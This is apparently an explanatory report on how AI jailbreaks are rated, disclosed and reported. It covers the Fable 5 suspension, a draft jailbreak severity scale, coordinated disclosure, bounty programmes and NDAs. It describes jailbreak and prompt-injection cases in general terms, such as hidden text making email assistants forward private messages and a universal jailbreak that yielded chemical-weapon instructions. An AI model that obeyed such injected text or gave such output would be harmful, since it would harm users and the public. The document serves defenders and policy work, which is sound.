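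Much therefore depends on Moussouris's account. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she says it didn't pay her, and her company sells help with handling vulnerabilities. She also sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department, so she was publicly criticising a department she advises. An unnamed source dismissed her to Axios as a "radical Democrat", which has no bearing on whether she described the report correctly. Her description broadly matches Anthropic's, but both come from the same side of the dispute. The government could have settled the matter by letting several outside experts read the report.

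Amazon stood to lose money from a shutdown because it had invested at least 13 billion dollars in Anthropic and, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*, also hosts Anthropic's models. That makes it less likely that Amazon exaggerated the finding to hurt Anthropic. Jassy may not have expected his remarks to lead to export controls.

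### How the controls ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June, the government allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5, the more dangerous version, returned first because Anthropic could control who used it. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

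The fix was a single filter aimed at the technique in Amazon's report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic said the filter blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also said that CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, had examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, the case for the shutdown is considerably weaker, but this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic.

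Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was wrong about the reported technique but largely right about the effect on defenders. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, and Moussouris complained in July that the model was still slowing defenders down after its return. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by a company whose founder sits on Amazon's board, reports that some users also had basic biology questions blocked.

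The filter may also do little against other techniques. Fable 5's safeguards as a whole did well in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's late-July comparison, but that test came after the fix, so it doesn't measure how strong they were in June.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" suggests that Anthropic now needed permission, although no law set out the requirements for getting it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Fable 6 The Return of the King* that everything remained ad hoc. OpenAI also had to give the government a preview of its GPT-5.6 models before releasing them widely in July.

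### A scale for jailbreaks

Officials knew that Fable 5 had a weakness, and Anthropic had told the public to expect jailbreaks, so lack of awareness doesn't explain this dispute. But officials and the company had no shared way of deciding whether this weakness called for a routine patch or a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that developers had no agreed standard for which findings were most urgent, and that governments had none for when to act.

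In early July, it published a draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The model for it was CVSS, a system that rates vulnerabilities in ordinary software from 0 to 10. CJS covers only jailbreaks that help with hacking, and scores each one on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
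|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | It works on a single bug | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
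| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Assessors add the four scores to get a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use. Otherwise, assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has revealed a previously unknown critical bug in widely used software, if no quick fix exists, or if someone could combine it with other jailbreaks.

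Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a serious bug in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because it gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would be rated CJS-0, because the bug is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero.

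By this reasoning, the Amazon finding would probably also be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were right. That rating wouldn't fully address the administration's concern, which was partly about what the bypass might reveal about the rest of the safeguards. The scale measures what a jailbreak has unlocked and doesn't account for what it suggests about jailbreaks that nobody has found yet. But officials using the scale could have tested whether other public models could do the same thing before they acted. Anthropic had checked the finding against GPT-5.5 and other models by the evening of the directive, so government testers with the same report could probably have done so within a day or two.

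Jailbreaks are scored against other available tools. If a rival company released a powerful hacking model with hardly any safeguards, every jailbreak that unlocks similar abilities in better-protected models would score lower, because attackers would have an easier option. The lower scores make sense for deciding whether to withdraw one particular model, since withdrawing it would protect almost nobody. But a government that watched only the scores could see them fall while the overall danger grew.

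### Criticism and later proposals

Resilient Cyber called the four axes a solid foundation but warned that the scale could repeat the mistakes of CVSS. For years, US federal agencies used CVSS scores to set deadlines for fixing software, although the scores didn't account for whether anybody was exploiting a bug or whether outsiders could reach the affected system. The government has since replaced those rules with a method that considers such circumstances. CJS similarly rates the technique without considering where the model is in use. The same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. Deployers would have to work out how serious a jailbreak is in their own systems, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, because most never did with CVSS.

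Another problem is that Anthropic and its partners are designing a scale for judging their own products. Researchers such as Barton-Cooper and Gleave already complain that developers dispute the severity of what they report. Resilient Cyber favors having an independent body run the scale and suggests OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system called AIVSS. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of AIVSS, which gives him or her a stake in the outcome. Anthropic is also represented among the founding members, so the two efforts could still merge.

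CNAS proposed a different way to rate jailbreaks on 26 June, four days before Anthropic outlined its axes. Both would rate how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, and how many people could obtain it. Where Anthropic rates ease of weaponization, CNAS suggested rating "depth", which is whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a whole conversation or a long task by an AI agent. Depth seems worth adding to CJS, since a jailbreak that fails after one reply is much less useful for a long attack.

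The larger difference is that CNAS would have the government assess reported jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each one, test it on other companies' models, rate it, and match the response to the rating, from a patch, through limiting access to users with verified identities, to withdrawal. This would deal with the conflict of interest and might have prevented the scramble of 12 June. But it would require skilled staff, and Axios reported in June that several White House departures had raised doubts about how much cybersecurity talent the administration still had.

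In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system resembles CVSS and grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria are close to Anthropic's, so the largest American developers seem to be converging on a common approach. But because the approach is the developers' own, a government that distrusts one of them may not accept that developer's rating in the next emergency.

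## When should a weakness be published, and who should be told first?

A researcher who finds a weakness in a neural network has to decide whom to tell first, how long to wait before publishing, and how much detail to include. Software researchers faced the same choices decades ago, and most now use coordinated disclosure.

### How software security arrived at coordinated disclosure

In November 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. The student seems to have intended no damage, but the worm spread out of control and disabled thousands of machines. Soon afterwards, the US Defense Department's research agency funded the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. The center became a go-between for people who found weaknesses and the companies that could fix them.

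In its early years, CERT/CC passed reports to the vendor and generally published nothing until a fix was ready. Vendors had little reason to hurry, and some left reports unanswered for a long time. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which meant publishing everything at once, sometimes including working attack code. Many of them used Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993. They argued that attackers often knew about the bugs already and that only embarrassment made companies act. But full disclosure left every customer exposed until the vendor wrote a patch.

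The compromise was private notice with a deadline. In 2000, CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a vulnerability 45 days after it was reported, whether or not the vendor had a fix. Google's Project Zero, which has looked for bugs in widely used software since 2014, made 90 days the best-known deadline. The deadline matters as much as the private notice, because a vendor can otherwise keep a researcher waiting indefinitely.

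Governments later wrote the practice into law. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software makers to have a disclosure process, and that US regulators require one from makers of medical devices. Since 1999, a catalogue called CVE has given publicly known vulnerabilities identification numbers, so everyone can tell which bug a warning is about.

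Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) explain in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* why publishing software vulnerabilities usually helps defenders. Within weeks, a vendor can often write a patch that removes the vulnerability, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers could also have found many of the bugs themselves, so permanent secrecy wouldn't have protected users for long.

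Even in software, a patch doesn't end the danger at once. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in the website software WordPress about 90 minutes after the patch came out in July 2026, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). A patch shows attackers which code has changed, so publishing a fix also reveals part of the weakness.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

The rule "publish once it's fixed" is ambiguous for AI. It could mean publishing when the developer has blocked the reported wording, or waiting for a defence against the whole class of attack, which may never come.

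One finding can also affect many developers, because attacks often transfer between models. A researcher who tells only one company leaves its competitors' customers exposed. But if the researcher tells 15 companies, hundreds of employees may learn about the attack, and any of them could leak it.

Some developers also release their models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, so that anyone can run the model on their own computer. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old copies. People keep running old versions of ordinary software too, but they usually want the update because they are the ones at risk. Someone who downloaded a model to misuse it has reason to keep the version that is easy to jailbreak. Prompt injection is more like a flaw in ordinary software, since the person running the model is usually the victim and will want a safer version.

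When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can change it overnight, often without users noticing, and the researcher may then be unable to show that the weakness ever existed. Researchers therefore need to keep dated records of what they did and which model they tested.

Early practice was inconsistent. According to Cattell and colleagues, CERT/CC published a note about a weakness in the malware detector Cylance in 2019, but the weakness never received a CVE number. A weakness in a system made by the email security company Proofpoint did. Some researchers later adopted the 90-day wait used for software flaws. In 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT could reveal parts of its training data. They told OpenAI on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later. That gave OpenAI time to respond, but 90 days is an arbitrary period for a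 problem that a company may be able to reduce in a week and never fully solve.

### When does a mistake count as a flaw?

Developers and researchers may not agree that there is anything to disclose. People expect a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use. As Cattell and colleagues point out, even thousands of missed emails may lead only to a routine update of the training data. A simple method for getting any email past the filter is much more serious. Some errors are unacceptable to a developer even once.

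Their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, would begin before anyone reports a problem. The developer would state a model's purpose and scope in an extended version of the model card, a document that many developers already publish. They define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside that purpose and scope, whereas FLARE-AI's definition depends on whether the behaviour allows a breach of a safety or security policy. An automated system would help check whether others can reproduce the problem. If the developer and the researcher still disagreed, an independent panel would decide.

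A developer could try to avoid reports by describing its model very narrowly. For example, a company might label its chatbot "for entertainment only", although thousands of people ask it about medicine doses. Cattell and colleagues anticipate this, and would extend the scope to common uses the developer hadn't foreseen. Their proposal would be especially useful for problems such as bias, which software security rules don't cover. It helps more with deciding whether a report is valid than with deciding when to publish it, and a panel may be too slow for a jailbreak that attackers are already using.

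### The cases for openness and restraint

In 2019, AI researchers had their first public argument about when to publish, over a model rather than a vulnerability. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages, initially withholding the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them pointed out that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a vulnerability.

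Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides were borrowing too freely from software security. Their example was criminals who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. The criminals exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases.

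That conclusion is about research that helps people misuse AI, so it doesn't apply directly to weaknesses in AI models, which developers can often at least reduce. But the questions behind it are still useful. The questions about attackers are whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The questions about defenders are whether they already knew, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution is possible, and how hard it would be to spread.

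Publishing a weakness mostly helps attackers who can apply a method but couldn't have discovered it, since experts may not need the publication and complete novices may not understand it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this middle group the "Goldilocks zone". A jailbreak prompt that anyone can copy and paste widens that zone to include nearly everyone who can use a chatbot. A general description of the same attack helps far fewer people, because readers still have to work out the wording.

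Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, everything gets published. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Researchers have most reason to withhold a method when it is easy to copy, hard to discover and impossible to fix soon, and most reason to publish it when people other than the developer can reduce the harm. These considerations can conflict, as Shevlane and Dafoe's example of master keys shows. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. But a hospital manager who learned of the problem could have put a separate lock on the medicine cupboard. Similarly, a company that learns of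 a new kind of prompt injection can restrict its email assistant even if it can't repair the model.

Researchers can often publish what an attack can do and how to limit the damage while holding back the working method. Outsiders then can't check the claim or test their own defences, but researchers can partly solve this by sharing the method privately with affected developers and with independent testers such as the UK AI Security Institute.

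### How much time does secrecy buy?

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers have a 5 percent chance each month of finding a weakness unaided. The chance that they have found it after *n* months is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. If researchers keep the weakness secret for two months while it is fixed, the chance that attackers find it in that time is about 10 percent, a risk many people would accept. If there is no fix and the researchers stay silent for 24 months, the chance is about 71 percent.

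The monthly chance may be higher now that attackers can use AI to look for weaknesses. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, an open-source developer was tempted to assume that others could easily rediscover any bug found with a language model, and to stop embargoing such bugs. In the table, only the monthly chance changes, from 5 to 20 percent.

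| Months of secrecy | Risk at 5% a month | Risk at 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 12 | 46% | 93% |
| 24 | 71% | More than 99% |

These figures don't justify publishing everything immediately, because attackers would then certainly know the weakness. Publication reduces harm only if it helps deployers protect themselves enough to outweigh this. Suppose that attackers cause the same harm in each month they know the weakness, starting the month after they find it. If they have a 5 percent chance of finding it each month, 24 months of silence would give them about 10 such months on average, while immediate publication would give them all 24. Publishing the full method would then reduce total harm only if the warning led deployers to cut the monthly harm by more than 59 percent. If the chance were 20 percent a month, attackers would have about 19 months even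 under silence, so a cut of 21 percent would be enough.

When a fix is two months away, the calculation favours waiting. At 5 percent a month, a warning would have to prevent 97.5 percent of the harm to justify publishing the method straight away.

A warning that leaves out the method does better than either full publication or silence. Suppose the warning gives attackers a hint that doubles their monthly chance of finding the weakness from 5 to 10 percent. They would then know the weakness for about 15 of the next 24 months on average, and deployers would have to cut the monthly harm by only about a third for the warning to be worthwhile.

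This simple model treats all attackers as one group. But an attacker who finds a weakness alone may keep it secret, whereas publication gives it to thousands of people, so the true thresholds for publishing a full method are probably higher. When no fix is coming, though, secrecy only delays discovery, and deployers need to know enough beforehand to limit the damage.

### The PHP leak

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites. In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two critical flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024. At the time, nobody knew how to exploit it, and the security team couldn't agree on a fix because every option caused other problems.

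On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and Wiz, another security firm, reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. These reports show that the monthly chance of discovery isn't constant, since a weakness can go unexploited for years and then become much easier to find when the tools improve. They don't show how quickly criminals would have found the flaw, because the teams were skilled and Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme.

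The group planned to publish the fix on 22 October, after preparing the largest web hosts. On 20 October, a user of the Hacker News forum posted the flaws' CVE numbers and claimed that they affected many versions of PHP and could let attackers take over servers (Poireault, 2026, *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*). Clint Gibler, who leads OpenAI's cyber research team, said "people everywhere began their own vuln hunting" (TechTarget, 2026, *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop*). The maintainers brought the release forward to 21 October.

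Two of the organisations that knew about the weakness before the public then made things worse. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. The software distributor Chainguard released the fix more than six hours early, so attackers could study it while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive didn't dispute the timing but objected to what the PHP Foundation said about it. More than 30 British government services went offline as a precaution.

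The security journalist Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, thought that the embargo had largely held, although TechTarget described the disclosure as unravelling. Counting from Calif's report, the flaws stayed secret from the public for 70 of the planned 72 days. That gave the maintainers time to write the fixes and prepare the big hosts, so the embargo was worth having. However, Amazon saw an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, three days before the forum post, as Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). The attackers may have obtained the details from someone or found the flaws themselves.

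Whittaker also credits luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. In late October, the security analyst Sanabria knew of no breaches, only successful attacks on decoy servers, and was thankful that Calif and another firm hadn't released their working attack code. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the same leak could have done far more damage. PHP had to complete one of the patch's fixes in November, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

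InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many website operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix and how to tell whether it had installed. Before the patch was out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the EU's emergency response team had told organisations to prepare. The EU team also suggested disconnecting exposed systems that they couldn't patch immediately. Organisations could follow this advice without knowing how the attack worked.

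### The lattice cryptography results

A disclosure in November went much more smoothly. Lattice cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers, protects data with mathematical problems about regular grids of points. An unreleased Anthropic model found a new quantum attack on one family of these problems, which includes problems that two US encryption standards rely on.

On 16 November, Anthropic shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside experts. Anthropic published its papers on 30 November, and the panel published a statement the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the new attack would need vastly more computation to break the current standards than older attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The result matters because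 making the standards larger would add less protection against quantum computers than experts had believed. CIRG expects others to improve the attack, but says it isn't yet clear whether that will threaten the standards.

The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they could, and design systems in which they can quickly replace one method with another. Readers therefore learned of the weakness, its severity and the right response on the same day. The trade press largely reported all this. The headline of *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) continues "not a reason to worry".

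Secrecy was much easier to manage for the lattice results than for PHP. The attack put nobody in immediate danger, there was no patch to distribute, and a leak would have done little harm. The panel also got the results from the company that had produced them. So the comparison doesn't show that a panel would have saved the PHP embargo. But independent experts needed only two weeks to write a useful assessment, and a researcher who finds a serious weakness in an AI system could ask for a similar assessment during an ordinary embargo.

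Anthropic and OpenAI handled a more dangerous set of findings differently. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly reported these to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They didn't publish the method, but urged everyone to move to newer standards that don't share the weaknesses. They also brought their own moves forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

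This is close to the warning without a method in the worked example. The companies gave a similar reason, that other laboratories are also making progress and so someone else may find the same weaknesses. According to the statement, there is no immediate threat to the public, but outsiders have to take that on trust. It would have been easier to believe if independent experts had seen the details and assessed the claim.

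### Whom to tell, and in what order

Suppose a researcher finds that a certain kind of hidden text makes four companies' email assistants forward private messages. No general fix exists, but each company can block the known examples, and customers can restrict what the assistant sends. The researcher could tell people in this order:

1. **The developers** should hear first, all four on the same day, since whichever fixes its product first might reveal the weakness in the others. They need the full method, the dates and versions tested, and the date on which the researcher intends to publish. If the researcher can't reach one of them, or suspects that many more products are affected, a go-between such as CERT/CC can help.

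2. **Government specialists** should hear at the same time if the weakness could cause severe harm, for example by exposing hospitals. Otherwise they can wait until there is advice for deployers. They need to know how much skill the attack takes, whether other models have the same weakness, and what nobody has tested yet. This should make it easier for them to judge whether the problem calls for a patch or something more drastic.

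3. **Deployers** should hear as soon as they can do something useful, even if no fix is ready. They need to know which products are affected, what to switch off or restrict, and how to check that a fix has worked. They rarely need the method. The developers usually have to send this warning, because only they know who their customers are.

4. **The public** should hear when the developers have blocked the known examples, or when the deadline passes. The announcement should say who was at risk, what users should do, and that similar attacks may still work. Researchers can publish more technical detail later, once it would help other researchers more than attackers.

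With thousands of deployers, the third and fourth steps will happen at almost the same time, because a warning sent to that many organisations won't stay private for long. The PHP leak also showed that even a rough description of a weakness can prompt people to search for it. An early warning should therefore focus on what to do ("require approval before the assistant sends anything") and reveal as little as possible about where the weakness lies.

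The deadline should depend on what people can do with the time. Sixty days may be reasonable if the developers are building a filter and report progress. If they have nothing further to try, waiting longer mostly leaves their customers uninformed. If a model's weights have been released, the developers can't recall the old copies however long the researcher waits, so the researcher should warn deployers early and be especially reluctant to publish a method that anyone can copy.

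If the weakness leaks or attackers start using it, there is no longer a reason to tell some people before others, and everyone needs the protective advice immediately. The researcher and the developers should write that advice at the start of the embargo. The PHP maintainers said in advance that they might release early if details became public or attacks began. An AI developer could give the same warning on the day it receives a report.

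## Where can researchers report a weakness, and on what terms?

A researcher can follow that order only if each developer has a channel for reports and someone who reads them. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to xAI's address for safety problems. He included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that he received only an automated response. xAI states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it takes every report seriously.

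Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. They found that 96 (36 percent) had no way for outsiders to report a vulnerability of any kind, and only 48 mentioned weaknesses specific to AI. Of the policies that addressed such weaknesses, 90 percent accepted reports of model stealing and 71 percent of prompt injection, but only 27 percent of jailbreaks. Yet most of the publicly recorded AI incidents that the researchers examined involved harmful content, which jailbreaks tend to produce.

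### What the largest developers accept

Many software companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses. *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (Axios, August 2024) reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers. Anthropic and OpenAI now each have one, but only for certain jailbreaks. Some programmes require a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids researchers from revealing what they find.

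| Where a jailbreak report goes | What the channel accepts | Who can use it | NDA | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Yes | $35,000 |
| Anthropic's hacking programme | Jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | No | None |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Yes | $50,000 |
| Google's feedback buttons | Harmful answers | Any user | No | None |
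| xAI's safety email address | Jailbreaks and prompt injection | Anyone | No | None |

In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants receive a set of harmful biological questions and free access to a model with the company's current safeguards. They earn the full reward if a single technique gets detailed answers to a wide range of the questions. OpenAI (2026) made its similar programme permanent in July and raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000.

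Anthropic is a partial exception to Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument that researchers outside these bounties have nowhere safe to report a jailbreak that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has offered a form where anyone can submit universal jailbreaks related to biological threats, and the May 2026 rules of its public bug bounty give an email address for other jailbreaks. But it isn't clear that the company's promise to acknowledge security reports within three business days applies to these emails.

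Researchers have better channels for reporting prompt injection. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks but covers injections that hijack a victim's AI agent at least half of the time. The threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it's high for this kind of attack. If a stranger emailed 1,000 people hidden instructions that worked one time in ten, about 100 assistants might follow them.

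Google's AI bug bounty bases its rewards on what an attack does to the victim. It pays up to $20,000 for attacks that change someone's account or data, and somewhat less for leaks of sensitive information, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Hidden text that makes an assistant send a user's files to a stranger could therefore earn a reward, but text that only makes it insult the user would not. Google asks researchers to report problems with the content of a model's answers through the feedback buttons in its products. Meta excludes jailbreaks from its programme too, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

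A researcher can also report a weakness to an outside buyer such as 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, which accepts weaknesses in many companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists a reward of $500 to $1,000 for getting past a model's guardrails, a small fraction of what Anthropic and OpenAI offer for a universal jailbreak in biology.

### Why developers treat jailbreaks differently

OpenAI and Google both argue that jailbreaks don't fit a bug bounty. In the rules of its security bounty, OpenAI said that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Google, as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

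Making a model resist jailbreaks in general takes years of work, and nobody has finished it. But Anthropic needed less than three weeks to build a filter for the technique that had led to Fable 5's withdrawal. A developer that can respond that quickly has good reason to want the report, even if a differently worded attack gets through later.

Google also has a practical argument for its feedback buttons. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, explain that the buttons automatically record details engineers need to diagnose a problem, such as the model version and the user's context. Reports written by hand often lack these details. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, however, they got no acknowledgement and found that they could complain about a particular answer but not describe a method. This makes the buttons suitable for a user who has received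 one bad answer, but not for a researcher who has found a technique that produces thousands of them.

Developers also have to worry about the volume of reports. In Grosse and Ebert's British survey, about a quarter of regular chatbot users had tried to get round a refusal, so a company that paid for every successful jailbreak would soon be paying for many trivial ones. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that anyone could find with a search engine. It is sensible to exclude jailbreaks based on severity, but a rule against all jailbreaks turns away the serious ones too.

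Paid reports about AI can be as useful as other bug reports. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. About one in six led a product team to reduce the problem, a rate similar to that of Google's bug bounties overall. This is only indirect evidence about jailbreaks, since the programme mainly covered security and abuse.

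### What the NDAs forbid

The best argument for an NDA is that a jailbreak published too early could help someone cause serious harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but object that the agreements last long after the danger has passed. Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty can't reveal any jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent, though they may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it. The rules for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which preceded its current programme, placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under the NDA.

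Suppose a participant finds three universal jailbreaks and the company takes five months to fix them. Without permission, the participant couldn't tell a legislator how long the fixes took, even if they kept the prompts secret. Readers of the company's safety reports would have no outside account to compare with those reports.

The agreements also make it harder to warn other developers. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), which covers ordinary security bugs, Anthropic urges researchers to report separately to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict these reports. The biology bounty's published terms make no exception for them. Read literally, the terms require a researcher whose jailbreak also works on an OpenAI model to get Anthropic's consent before telling OpenAI. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call the position legally ambiguous, which may be enough to stop a cautious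 researcher from warning other companies.

Anthropic sets itself a much shorter limit when it finds bugs in other companies' software. It aims to share the details after 30 days for serious bugs and 45 days for others, though the timing also depends on when a patch comes out. Biology justifies more secrecy than this, because instructions for making a weapon stay dangerous and a blocked jailbreak may help others find one that still works. These risks justify withholding the model's answers and the exact prompts, but not the fact that a jailbreak existed or how long the company took to block it.

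Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an NDA that would cover harmful outputs and full prompts but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the problem or an agreed period had passed. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers about the problem.

Anthropic already offers similar terms for jailbreaks that help with hacking. After the government suspended Fable 5, Anthropic opened a programme on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks in that model. Researchers don't sign an NDA, can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think public pressure explains why this programme is much more open than the biology one. Biology and cyber jailbreaks also pose different dangers, which probably explains some of the difference, but not why a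 biology researcher can't warn another developer.

Strict terms may also drive skilled people away. When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on Hacker News were mostly critical, and one wrote that the topic interested them but that an NDA was "a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many researchers stay away, but some jailbreakers do skip private channels and post their findings on X.

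### Who decides how serious a jailbreak is

Developers usually grade the reports they receive themselves. Anthropic sets its biology rewards using an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion". A company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has a reason to call a jailbreak minor, and a participant who disagrees can't show the evidence to anyone else. Adam Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has contacts at others, but it still finds that companies dispute how serious a weakness is and set the timetable for fixes themselves.

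Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is a step towards grading jailbreaks publicly, but it covers only hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish a rubric for every serious kind of jailbreak, detailed enough for an outside expert to apply. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent assessor. A developer could overrule the assessor only with its leadership's approval. It would also have to count each such decision in published statistics, so a company that kept overruling its assessors would have to explain why.

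### One report for many developers

Better terms at each company wouldn't help much when a weakness affects a dozen of them. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting such a flaw to everyone affected could mean a day or more of filling in forms. They helped create FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool launched on 1 July 2026 that is meant to replace those forms with one.

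To design it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and groups that keep databases of AI incidents. Only three let people report anonymously. Nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between seven and 53 fields. Someone reporting a jailbreak can't use all 12 systems, because one of them, OpenAI's security bounty, doesn't accept jailbreaks.

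Between June and August 2025, the team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers wanted a short form, while the people who process reports wanted more detail. Developers, for instance, need to know which version of a model has the problem and whether the researcher used it through a website or another company's product, but most forms ask only for the model's name.

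FLARE-AI tries to satisfy both groups by asking only what is relevant. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the third question is yes, the form stops and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be illegal, even as evidence. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions follow. For example, someone reporting a chatbot that accidentally misstates medicine doses doesn't have to describe an attacker. Six fields are required, but a researcher can fill in up to 30.

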